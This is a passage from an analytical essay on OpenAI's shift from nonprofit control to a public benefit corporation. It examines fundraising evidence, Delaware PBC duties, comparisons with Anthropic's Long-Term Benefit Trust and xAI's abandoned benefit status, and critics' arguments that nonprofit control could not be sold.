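In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many potential investors in its recent funding rounds had declined to take part because of its unusual governance. The terms of a round can't show this, because they cover only the investors who took part. Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than OpenAI was seeking. Both accounts could be true, since many investors could have refused while others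 offered more than enough. In that case, nonprofit control may have reduced OpenAI's choice of investors, or the price they would pay, without leaving it short of money in that round.

OpenAI was also writing to a regulator who could block the restructuring, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly it needed to restructure. By then it was defending a plan that still let the nonprofit appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Whatever had put investors off, OpenAI evidently thought it could raise enough money while the nonprofit kept that power.

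### Fundraising after the nonprofit kept control

When Altman announced the reversal on 5 May 2025, he told reporters it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company". But he said OpenAI did not want to be one, and that the revised structure was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise". He had good reason to sound confident, since he did not want to scare off investors. Still, he was describing a much smaller drawback to keeping the nonprofit in control than OpenAI's December claim of need had implied.

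SoftBank had more at stake than almost anyone, but its finance chief said on an earnings call after the reversal that, from SoftBank's perspective, "nothing has really changed". The reversal would have been a serious problem for SoftBank if it had insisted on an end to nonprofit control. Its reaction suggests that SoftBank cared more about the equity, or that it did not expect the nonprofit to use its control in ways that would hurt shareholders.

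The recapitalization that October gave investors shares before the end-of-year deadline. According to CalMatters, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. The foundation can appoint the company's directors and intervene on safety through a special committee.

OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion by May 2025. The Foundation's $130 billion stake implies a valuation of about $500 billion in October 2025, and by June 2026 it had reached $852 billion. Valuations like these usually come from the price investors pay for shares, so they show that a charity's power to appoint the board did not stop investors from buying.

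On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares on the stock market. It had not decided on the timing and said that some of its plans would probably be easier as a private company. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). In November, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, also expected it to be ready in 2027.

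That September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Nonprofit control may have been part of the reason, but OpenAI's losses were also widening and its rival Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, either of which could make investors cautious about a company of any legal form. Even the lower valuation was about eight times that of October 2024.

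These events count against the claim that OpenAI had to end nonprofit control to raise enough money. They are not a controlled test, because OpenAI removed the profit caps at the same time as it changed its legal form, and AI companies were attracting enormous investment anyway. OpenAI might have raised money on better terms without nonprofit control, but nobody can know how much better.

A more serious difficulty is that the nonprofit's control had itself narrowed. Its board had once managed the business, but now it chose the directors of a corporation that also had to consider shareholders. Musk's lawyers argued that even this power was mostly a formality. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that in closing they described the Foundation as only nominally in charge. Marc Toberoff, another of his lawyers, told reporters that all but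 one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and asked which organisation controlled the other.

The lawyers were trying to win a case, but if they were right, investors have shown only that they will accept weak nonprofit control. Nobody has shown that investors would supply hundreds of billions of dollars to a company whose nonprofit board might sacrifice their returns. The evidence still counts against the December 2024 plan, because OpenAI could have kept at least this much nonprofit control and still raised money.

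Some critics think investors may not have understood the risk. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wrote in Fortune (2026) that it had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks before an IPO. If the coalition is right that some investors would be surprised by the nonprofit's role, part of the money raised since 2025 came from people who had not thought about it, although the large investors who negotiated conditions in 2024 and 2025 certainly had.

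Other charities also control large companies. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92% of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its company. One of his examples was the trust that runs a school for disadvantaged children in Pennsylvania and owns the much larger Hershey chocolate business.

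A charitable school trust controls Hershey, which also has outside shareholders, so charitable control and conventional stock can coexist. The trust wants Hershey to make money because the money pays for the school, and in this respect its interests match those of the other shareholders. The OpenAI nonprofit's purpose, by contrast, might require the company to delay a profitable product or help a competitor. An investor who is comfortable with Hershey's trust could therefore reasonably be nervous about control by OpenAI's nonprofit.

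### What the trial revealed about the board's reasons

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, but most of the testimony was about earlier events, so it didn't produce a detailed account of why the board wanted to give up control. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told Musk's lawyers not to go into detail on the 2025 recapitalization. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that she was annoyed when the removal of the profit caps came up anyway and Musk's side treated it as central to the case. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, so neither had to decide whether OpenAI needed the change.

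The testimony about capital mostly supports OpenAI's 2019 decision. Altman said a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that the founders, including Musk, had concluded early on that they would need a for-profit to attract talent and raise large sums. Musk wanted to control it, and the others objected.

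OpenAI's argument that it needed more capital is hard to dispute for 2019. Donations had fallen far short, and Nadella testified that Microsoft took the risk "when no one else was willing to sponsor" the laboratory. But OpenAI solved that problem by creating a for-profit under the nonprofit's control. Needing a for-profit does not imply needing to free it from the nonprofit, which was the new step in December 2024. Taylor told the court that the new company could attract a broad range of investors, but he was describing the 2025 structure, in which the nonprofit still appoints the board.

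### Capital weighed against control

OpenAI did not compare the plan's benefits with its drawbacks in the post. Dorff told Engadget he was unsure that "any number" would let the nonprofit do its job without control. His objection concerns what a charity may give up in exchange for money, so it would apply even if every investor had insisted on the change.

Whether the December 2024 plan would have served the mission better also depends on the alternative. It might well have been better than a slow decline under the old structure. But OpenAI could also have removed the caps, issued shares and let the nonprofit appoint the board, which is roughly what it did ten months later. Compared with that option, the only advantage of ending nonprofit control would have been any extra money investors were willing to put into a company that no charity controlled.

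Some of that money may not have been worth having. On the day of the reversal, Altman said that many investors thought OpenAI was a great business but did not care about its mission, and that he was "happy not to have their money". Ten days later, in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI presented investors' refusals as a problem. Under the 2019 design, the warning was supposed to put off people who would not accept that the mission came first, so some refusals were a sign that it was working. Those refusals would harm the mission only if the remaining investors could not fund it. To justify giving up nonprofit control on these grounds, OpenAI would have had to identify an amount that it needed and could not raise while the nonprofit appointed the board. It gave no such figure in December 2024.

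## The public benefit corporation and the comparison with Anthropic and xAI

If the nonprofit gave up control, OpenAI's new legal form would become the main thing tying its business to the mission. OpenAI's December 2024 post described the form's duty to balance competing interests and said that "many others" use the form. Both statements are accurate, but the duty is reassuring only if it is strict, and others' use of the form is reassuring only if they were in a similar position to OpenAI.

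### What Delaware law requires

A PBC is a for-profit corporation with a few extra rules, set out in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law. General corporate law otherwise applies. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. This can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The listed examples include medical, scientific, artistic and religious effects.

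Under section 365, the board must manage the company in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the certificate.

The law does not rank or weight these interests. A director meets the duty to balance them by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

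Directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Someone harmed by a PBC's product might have other legal claims, but could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can do that. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only own 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

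At OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, 2% would have been about $3.1 billion of stock. The nonprofit would have qualified easily if its stake was worth close to the $30 billion reported in the press. Most critics would have had to wait for OpenAI to list its shares, which would have lowered the requirement to $2 million.

Even a shareholder who won might not get damages from the directors. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance the three interests by a director without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise.

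Under the law, owning the company's stock also does not by itself create a conflict of interest that disqualifies a director from a balancing decision. OpenAI's 2019 rules were much stricter, allowing only directors without a financial stake to vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, so directors largely assess their own performance. A company can commit in its certificate or bylaws to report more often, publish the statement or use an outside standard. Delaware does not require annual reporting or publication, although the Fletcher School describes an annual report to the public.

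Finally, a company can stop being a PBC. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required approval from two-thirds of a company's voting stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. Legislators removed these special votes in 2020. The board must now propose the change and a majority of the voting stock must approve it, as with other certificate amendments, unless the company has set itself a higher threshold. If the December 2024 plan had left the nonprofit with a minority of the votes and no special rights, the board and the other shareholders could have dropped PBC status over the nonprofit's objection.

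### Charities, PBCs and B Corps

Jens Dammann, a professor of corporate law at the University of Texas, told Engadget that the key feature of a nonprofit is its "non-distribution constraint". A nonprofit can make a profit but cannot pay it out to owners. A PBC can pay out its profits, but it gets no special tax treatment for its public purpose, as Cyprus Mail noted in an explainer on OpenAI's plan.

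Section 363 of Delaware's corporation law also now bars nonprofit corporations without stock, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, from merging with a PBC, so a charity can't become a PBC that way. The rule didn't affect the December 2024 plan because only the for-profit would have changed its form.

A PBC is a legal form of company, though people often confuse it with a B Corp, which is a company certified by the nonprofit B Lab. Certified companies can use B Lab's logo if they complete a self-assessment and pay an annual fee, but the certification has no legal force. B Lab wanted something more permanent, so it helped write a model law and lobbied states to adopt it. Maryland was the first, in 2010, and Delaware passed its own version in 2013. OpenAI proposed to become a Delaware PBC and did not mention B Corp certification.

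### One safety decision under two sets of duties

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model, and late tests suggest that it could help someone carry out a very damaging cyberattack. The results are ambiguous, and resolving them would delay the release by three months and cost $2 billion in sales.

A charity's board can consider the $2 billion, like any loss to investors, only for its effect on the charitable purpose. For example, the money could pay for safety research, and customers who leave might go to a less careful developer. The directors must either wait or release the model, whichever they conclude serves the purpose better, so their duty does not always favour caution.

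A PBC's board has more room. Say its directors estimate a 5% chance that the release leads to $100 billion of harm to people outside the company. The expected harm is 0.05 × $100 billion, or $5 billion, against $2 billion in lost sales (treating the sales, for simplicity, as the shareholders' loss). Directors who count a dollar of harm to outsiders the same as a dollar lost by shareholders should delay. If they give harm to outsiders a weight of *w*, they should delay only when

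*w* × $5 billion > $2 billion,

which means when *w* is more than 0.4. A board that uses 0.5 will delay and one that uses 0.3 will release the model. Delaware law doesn't specify *w*, so both boards have probably done their duty. The directors could also disagree about the 5%. At 1%, the expected harm falls to $1 billion and even equal weights favour release.

The example shows how much discretion the law gives directors, although no real board would decide this way and putting a price on a catastrophe is questionable at best.

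| | Charity's board | PBC's board |
|---|---|---|
| How the $2 billion counts | Only through its effect on the purpose | As an interest in its own right |
| If delay would serve the mission better | Must delay | May delay or release |
| Directors who own shares in the business | Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, could not vote on such a conflict | May generally vote |
| Who can challenge the decision | Mainly the attorney general | Shareholders with enough stock |

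The PBC form gives legal protection to directors who want to be cautious, but it puts little pressure on those who don't. In a conventional corporation, directors would be safest defending a delay as good for shareholders in the long run, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the company's reputation. In a PBC, they can openly say they delayed to protect the public.

The terms of the October 2025 recapitalization suggest that the attorneys general did not think the standard duty was enough. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the new company's board must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so it could not weigh the $2 billion in such a decision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agreement with California also lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. PBCs do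 not have these safeguards by default, and OpenAI did not offer them in December 2024.

Critics objected to the balancing duty even after OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. According to Lawfare, they complained that under the revised plan, key decision-makers would lose their "primary fiduciary duty" to put the charitable mission above everything else. This objection applies more strongly to the December 2024 plan, which would probably have removed the nonprofit's control as well.

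### Why the company's documents matter

Dammann told Engadget that the legal constraints on PBCs "aren't very strict", and that they are even weaker when the public benefit is very broad, because a company committed to the general good can defend almost any decision. OpenAI's mission is arguably as broad as a public benefit can be.

In the cyberattack example, directors could defend the delay as protecting humanity, but they could also defend the release as giving more people a valuable tool. Altman wrote in a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI published, that providing a service that helps so many people was one of the most direct ways he could imagine to fulfil the mission. On that view, most sales also advance the public benefit, and the directors would rarely see any conflict to balance.

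If OpenAI had named a narrower benefit, such as "preventing the release of models that could cause mass casualties", the board would have found it much harder to justify ignoring a warning from its testers. But even then the board would have had to weigh that benefit against profit. A business law professor at the University of Pennsylvania told Engadget that one cannot tell from a dual purpose how much profit a company will sacrifice when the two goals conflict.

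A PBC's certificate, bylaws and shareholder agreements can contain very strong protections for its purpose, or very few. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor, said that what matters a lot in a PBC is "what the private arrangements are". OpenAI could have used these documents to put the mission first in safety decisions, require a large majority to give up PBC status, or let the nonprofit choose most of the directors.

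OpenAI's December 2024 post described none of these arrangements, so outsiders could not tell whether the new company would be a strict PBC or a conventional company with a public benefit stated in its certificate. The board was still evaluating the plan, so the omission does not show that the final documents would have been weak.

Without such provisions, a PBC depends heavily on its shareholders. Ann Lipton, then a corporate law professor at Tulane, told Cyprus Mail that shareholders in practice dictate how closely a PBC keeps to its mission. She thought the only reason to choose the form was to make a public declaration, with no "real enforcement power behind it". This is a little too strong, because large shareholders can sue, though they also have the most to gain from the $2 billion in sales.

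### Protection against a takeover

OpenAI did not mention takeovers in the post, but an unnamed source at the company said the PBC form would provide a "safe harbor" if a rival tried to buy it, according to a press report cited by Engadget. The source said the form would give OpenAI more flexibility to refuse.

The likely concern was the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court case about the cosmetics company. Under certain conditions, such as when a board has decided to sell control of the company, directors must seek the best price for shareholders, even if they prefer the values of a lower bidder.

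In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how a PBC differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered far more than the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth. In Gadinis's view, the directors would therefore have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. A PBC's directors could have considered what Musk would do with the company as well as the price he offered.

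Dammann was "fairly confident" that Revlon does not apply to PBCs, but Dorff pointed out that no court had ruled on it. Cyprus Mail reported that some legal experts worried that publicly traded PBCs are easier takeover targets, because a bidder can tell shareholders that the company is not maximizing profit. Both views could be right, since the law may let directors reject an offer, but shareholders who want the money can elect new directors.

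Takeover defence is a poor reason to prefer the December 2024 plan to the existing structure. Investors in the for-profit had no power to choose who ran it, so buying them out would not have given a rival control. The nonprofit had no shares to buy, and Dorff thought it would not have to sell even when an ordinary board would. The plan would have given the company voting shareholders, creating most of the takeover risk that the PBC form was supposed to reduce. OpenAI may have recognised this, which would explain its reported interest in special voting rights for the nonprofit.

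### The companies that OpenAI pointed to

In the December post, OpenAI attached links to the words "used by many others" but named no other PBC. It said the PBC structure would let it raise money on conventional terms "like others in this space", which suggests it had AI companies in mind. In May 2025, Altman wrote that PBCs had become "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs like Anthropic and X.ai", and he also mentioned the clothing company Patagonia.

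Many companies were already PBCs. Cyprus Mail cites Dammann's count of 19 publicly traded ones in December 2023, and private examples include the crowdfunding company Kickstarter. Like OpenAI, the software developer Veeva Systems began in another form. It went public in 2013 as a conventional corporation and became a PBC in 2021. But ABC News notes that the listed PBCs were all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, and Veeva was adding a public purpose to an ordinary company, while OpenAI would have been replacing a duty that put the mission first.

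The most relevant comparison is with the AI companies Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. xAI, Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok.

### Anthropic's additional safeguard

Anthropic began as a Delaware PBC, but its leaders decided this was not enough. The company explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status gave directors "legal latitude" to consider the public interest but left them accountable only to shareholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic argued that this was a particular problem in AI, because the technology could do great harm to people who have no contract with the company and so no way to bargain over it.

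Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder". The trust has the same purpose as the company and five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect grew in stages, and Anthropic committed to giving it a majority of the board within four years. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the trust the company's main innovation on the basic PBC form.

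Anthropic meant the trust for extreme events and decisions like the one in the cyberattack example, and did not expect it to interfere in everyday business. For example, the trust was meant to make sure that leaders had reasons to check a future model for catastrophic risks rather than rush to release it first.

The trust has weaknesses of its own. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, although the trustees elect their successors. Large enough majorities of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and justified it by saying that the trust was experimental.

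When Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, the trust still had the right to elect most of the board. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company described three main sources of voting power:

- The trust elects a majority of the directors. Stokel-Walker puts this at four of seven.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
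- The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each.

The trust's share and the founders' share carry no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that public shareholders cannot have more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares they buy. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

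It is not clear how independent the trust would be in a serious conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule it if they have the employees' support. Kevin Frazier, director of a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. He also had not seen any explicit requirement that decisions about releasing dangerous models go to the board. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so the arrangement has barely been tested in a public company.

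The trust is relevant to the argument about OpenAI even if it works imperfectly. OpenAI cited Anthropic as a company that used the PBC form, but Anthropic had publicly said the form was not enough and had added a body without a financial stake to choose directors. OpenAI already had such a body, its nonprofit board, and the December 2024 plan would have taken away the board's control.

Anthropic's example also weakens OpenAI's claim about investors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing. Its investors had known since 2023 that people with no interest in their returns would eventually choose most of the board. They may have expected the founders to keep the trust in check, or the trust to stay out of commercial decisions, but they did not insist that only shareholders could choose directors.

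### xAI's abandoned status

xAI was a worse example, because it had stopped being a benefit corporation before OpenAI published its plan.

Musk incorporated xAI in 2023 in Nevada, which has its own benefit corporation law. Peterson first reported the company's benefit corporation status in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, for The Information. Its stated purpose, to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", is as broad as OpenAI's mission. However, The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year and xAI to publish a report on its public impact. These duties were stricter on paper than Delaware's.

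In practice they seem to have had little effect. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarizes an August 2025 CNBC investigation, which found that xAI had not delivered the annual reports. State records showed that it had given up the status in May 2024. The company did not publicly announce the change, and a year later Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff was still describing it as a public benefit corporation.

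xAI had therefore dropped the status about seven months before OpenAI's December 2024 post, and about a year before Altman cited it as an example. He probably didn't know. The change was in public records, but even Musk's own lawyer seems to have missed it, and Fortune also listed xAI as a PBC in its report on OpenAI's reversal. The mistake does not undermine the December post directly, since OpenAI did not name xAI there.

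xAI's departure does, however, remove one of the two AI examples supporting Altman's claim that the form was standard. It also shows how easily a company can leave the form when no outsider can stop it. The reporting doesn't explain why xAI left, so it is unclear whether xAI found the obligations a burden or just thought the label wasn't worth keeping.

The press had also helped make the public benefit corporation look more established than it was. Peterson and The Decoder both described xAI as following OpenAI and Anthropic in adopting the form, although OpenAI's for-profit was not a benefit corporation at the time. Less than two years later, OpenAI cited xAI as an example to follow.

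### Whether the precedent fits OpenAI

Anthropic and xAI chose their legal forms when they were founded. Neither company was controlled by a charity, so neither had to consider whether a charity should give up control. Dorff told Engadget that turning a for-profit into a PBC is routine and that companies do it "all the time", but he called changing the nonprofit's ownership interest in the for-profit controversial. The example of Anthropic and xAI gives no guidance on that change.

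OpenAI could also have used the PBC form in 2019, when it designed its capped-profit company. Delaware's PBC law was almost six years old by then, but OpenAI said that "no pre-existing structure we know of strikes the right balance" between raising capital and serving the mission. It needed to explain what had changed if it was to rely on the form in 2024.

Altman gave OpenAI's reason for dropping capped profits in his May 2025 letter. He wrote that the cap made sense when it looked as though one effort to build AGI might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Limiting what investors can take is important if their company might capture most of the value of AGI. When several companies share the market, extreme profits are less likely, and a cap mostly makes the company that has one less attractive to investors than its competitors.

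OpenAI's best reply is that it only needed to show that a company could pursue a mission and raise large sums as a PBC, not that Anthropic was a precedent for a charity giving up control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) supports this, describing PBCs as a "known quantity to investors" that set no limit on returns. Anthropic's founders also cared a great deal about safety and still chose a for-profit corporation. Fan and Nguyen identify concern about AI safety as a reason behind all three companies' structures. OpenAI might say that if people with that concern could accept a PBC, the form cannot be inherently reckless.

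That is a good argument for ordinary shares and a familiar legal form. But Altman made it in the letter where he announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The precedent supported either plan because it did not depend on who appointed the company's board, so it gave OpenAI no reason to choose the December 2024 plan over the one that replaced it.

Lévesque (2026) is more sceptical, finding that none of these structures makes much difference. Her report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, is titled *Public Good or Private Gain?* and compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is a conventional corporation, OpenAI has been a charity, a capped-profit company and a PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque,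 2026), which announced the report, she predicts that stock market listings will further reduce the incentive to put the mission first and give activist shareholders and securities law more influence.

If she is right, OpenAI's critics may have overestimated how much nonprofit control was protecting. The events of November 2023 partly support her, because an employee revolt and investor pressure quickly reversed the board's dismissal of Altman. However, three companies are a small sample, and they faced similar competition and costs. Their ordinary commercial decisions also may not show how a trust or a charity's board would act in the rare emergency it exists to handle.

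OpenAI's restructuring is evidence that legal structure can matter. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could scrutinize the December 2024 plan, and after talks with them OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. No charity controlled xAI, and when it gave up its public benefit status, most people did not notice for more than a year.

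## The nonprofit's change from controlling the company to funding charity

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have stopped running OpenAI and become a large grant-making charity. OpenAI presented this as an improvement because the nonprofit would finally have money and staff. Critics thought it would be giving up its most important asset, control of the company. Both sides used "control" to mean several different things, and the nonprofit, as a shareholder, would have kept more of some kinds of control than others.

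### Four things called control

The nonprofit's broadest power was to direct the business. Its board could delay a product, cancel a contract or move computing power to safety research, even if the executives disagreed. Not For Private Gain called this "management-level" control in its November 2025 statement.

A parent company that can only appoint and remove leaders has narrower power. It can choose people who share its aims, but it can't overrule them, and in a PBC those people must also consider shareholders. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote the campaign's letters, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin* that becoming a PBC would by itself "dramatically weaken" the nonprofit's ability to direct the business. He and Michael Dorff made a similar case in Tech Policy Press in June 2025, after OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would choose the directors.

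The nonprofit also had the right to decide what happened to AGI. It could have offered people subsidized access or handed the technology to a government body, according to the April 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain. The letter quotes an early interview in which Altman said OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no one group of investors should have that.

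Finally, the nonprofit was answerable to the attorneys general, though only for its own decisions. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". While the nonprofit ran the company, she could ask whether almost any major decision served those beneficiaries.

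A minority shareholder with one vote per share and no special rights would have kept little of this:

| | The nonprofit in 2024 | The nonprofit as a minority shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the business | Could give orders on any matter | Could only vote on major transactions, such as a merger |
| Appointing and removing leaders | Could dismiss the chief executive | Would have a minority of the votes for directors, who would choose the chief executive |
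| Deciding what happens to AGI | Decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and would govern it | No say by default |
| Answering to the attorneys general | For how it ran the company | For its grants, and for how it voted and sold its shares |

Under OpenAI's proposal, the attorneys general could still have challenged the nonprofit for selling its shares too cheaply, for example, but they could not have used charity law to challenge the company for releasing a dangerous model. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was therefore nearly right when he said in the charity's *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* that they "would no longer have any say" over the company.

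### A safety-minded rival close to AGI

The Charter's promise to stop competing with such a rival and assist it would have worked differently under the two structures. For example, a small laboratory with an excellent safety record might be a year away from AGI while OpenAI is 18 months away.

In 2024, the nonprofit's board would have decided whether the laboratory fit the Charter's description. If so, the board could have ordered the for-profit to stop its own training runs and lend researchers, computing power and intellectual property to the laboratory. Investors had agreed in writing that the Charter took priority over their stakes. The signatories of the April 2025 letter thought the nonprofit could offer the same help to another American company, or to the US government, if OpenAI's real worry was that a Chinese company would build AGI first.

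Under the December 2024 plan, the PBC's board would have decided whether the company should stop, and it would have had to consider shareholders who could lose most of their investment. The nonprofit could only have argued for stopping. The signatories warned that even if the PBC adopted the Charter, it could later abandon the promise without a reason based on the mission.

The nonprofit would have gained the option of supporting a developer other than OpenAI. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, discussed the expected restructuring with Wiblin in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024), recorded shortly before the announcement. She realized during the interview that an independent foundation with cash could "decide which horse to back", and might choose a safer developer.

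If the nonprofit funded the laboratory while OpenAI kept competing, that would fulfil only half of the promise. OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and the funding might make the race faster. The nonprofit's wealth would also be in OpenAI's shares, so it would probably lose money if the laboratory won.

It is hard to know whether OpenAI's board would ever have honoured the promise, because a board that wanted to continue could always decide that the rival's values were not good enough. Not for Private Gain (2026) found in September 2026 that OpenAI had given little public sign of how it then viewed the promise.

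### A board that loses confidence in its chief executive

The nonprofit's board faced this situation in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI executives had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour by Altman. In one example, he allegedly said, falsely, that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing.

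The board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not make the decision last. Lovely points out that the employees who revolted had billions of dollars in equity sales at stake. Chan Loui told Wiblin that the nonprofit's original staff had all moved into the business, which left few people to defend the nonprofit's interests.

Under the December 2024 plan, the decision would have belonged to the PBC's board. To force it, the nonprofit would have had to win a shareholder vote to change the directors. Not For Private Gain estimated from press reports that the nonprofit would have owned between 9% and 19% of the company. With 19% of the votes, it would have needed about 38% of the other shareholders' votes for a majority, and with 9%, about 45%. Many of those votes would have belonged to investors who had made their funding conditional on ending nonprofit control.

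### OpenAI's case for a charity with money and staff

OpenAI said in its December 2024 post that the existing structure did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit". The nonprofit was doing little else. Chan Loui noted that it had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, and Wiblin described its board as part-time volunteers. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its operations into the for-profit. In 2024 the nonprofit gave out $7.6 million in grants, while investors valued the company it controlled at roughly 20,000 times that amount.

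OpenAI could have made a stronger case for this change. Control helps a nonprofit prevent harm, but does not by itself bring the benefits of AI to people who can't pay for them. Somebody has to fund AI tools for poor clinics, or research into diseases that no company expects to profit from. The nonprofit's residual claim would have paid for such work only after investors had reached their caps, which might never happen. Shares in the public benefit corporation could provide money much sooner.

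OpenAI's description of its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system" supports this case. If AGI arrives gradually, its benefits and harms have already begun, and a charity that waits for one decisive moment will start too late. OpenAI also wrote in the post that its first product had let it begin delivering the mission's benefits before AGI.

This is a good argument for giving the nonprofit money, but it doesn't explain why the nonprofit should give up control in return. The April 2025 letter pointed out that the nonprofit was already free to run charitable programmes. OpenAI soon stopped treating control and charity as alternatives. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it wrote that the nonprofit would control the PBC and, as a large shareholder, would also have "expanded resources".

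Seeing the mission as continuous may even strengthen the case for the nonprofit to control the company. If AGI does not arrive at a single moment, the decisions that shape it are spread over years of model releases, and the nonprofit would need a say in all of them.

In April 2025, while still planning to end nonprofit control, OpenAI set up a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. The commission, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, had 90 days to report. According to Obsolete, the advisers had deep connections in California but no clear experience in AI governance. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of Californian nonprofits, called the commission "a calculated PR stunt". That may be too harsh, because people with experience of community work are suited to advising on grants. But the commission's job did not include advising on whether the nonprofit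 should give up control to get the money for them.

### The argument that control cannot be sold

The fullest objection to the plan is in the Not For Private Gain letter, addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its signatories included Dorff, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and ten people who had worked at OpenAI. They made the letter public on 23 April 2025, according to Booth, in *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

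1. The law ties the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company, to its charitable purpose.
2. That purpose is to make sure AGI benefits everyone. It is not to build AGI, make money or do good in general.
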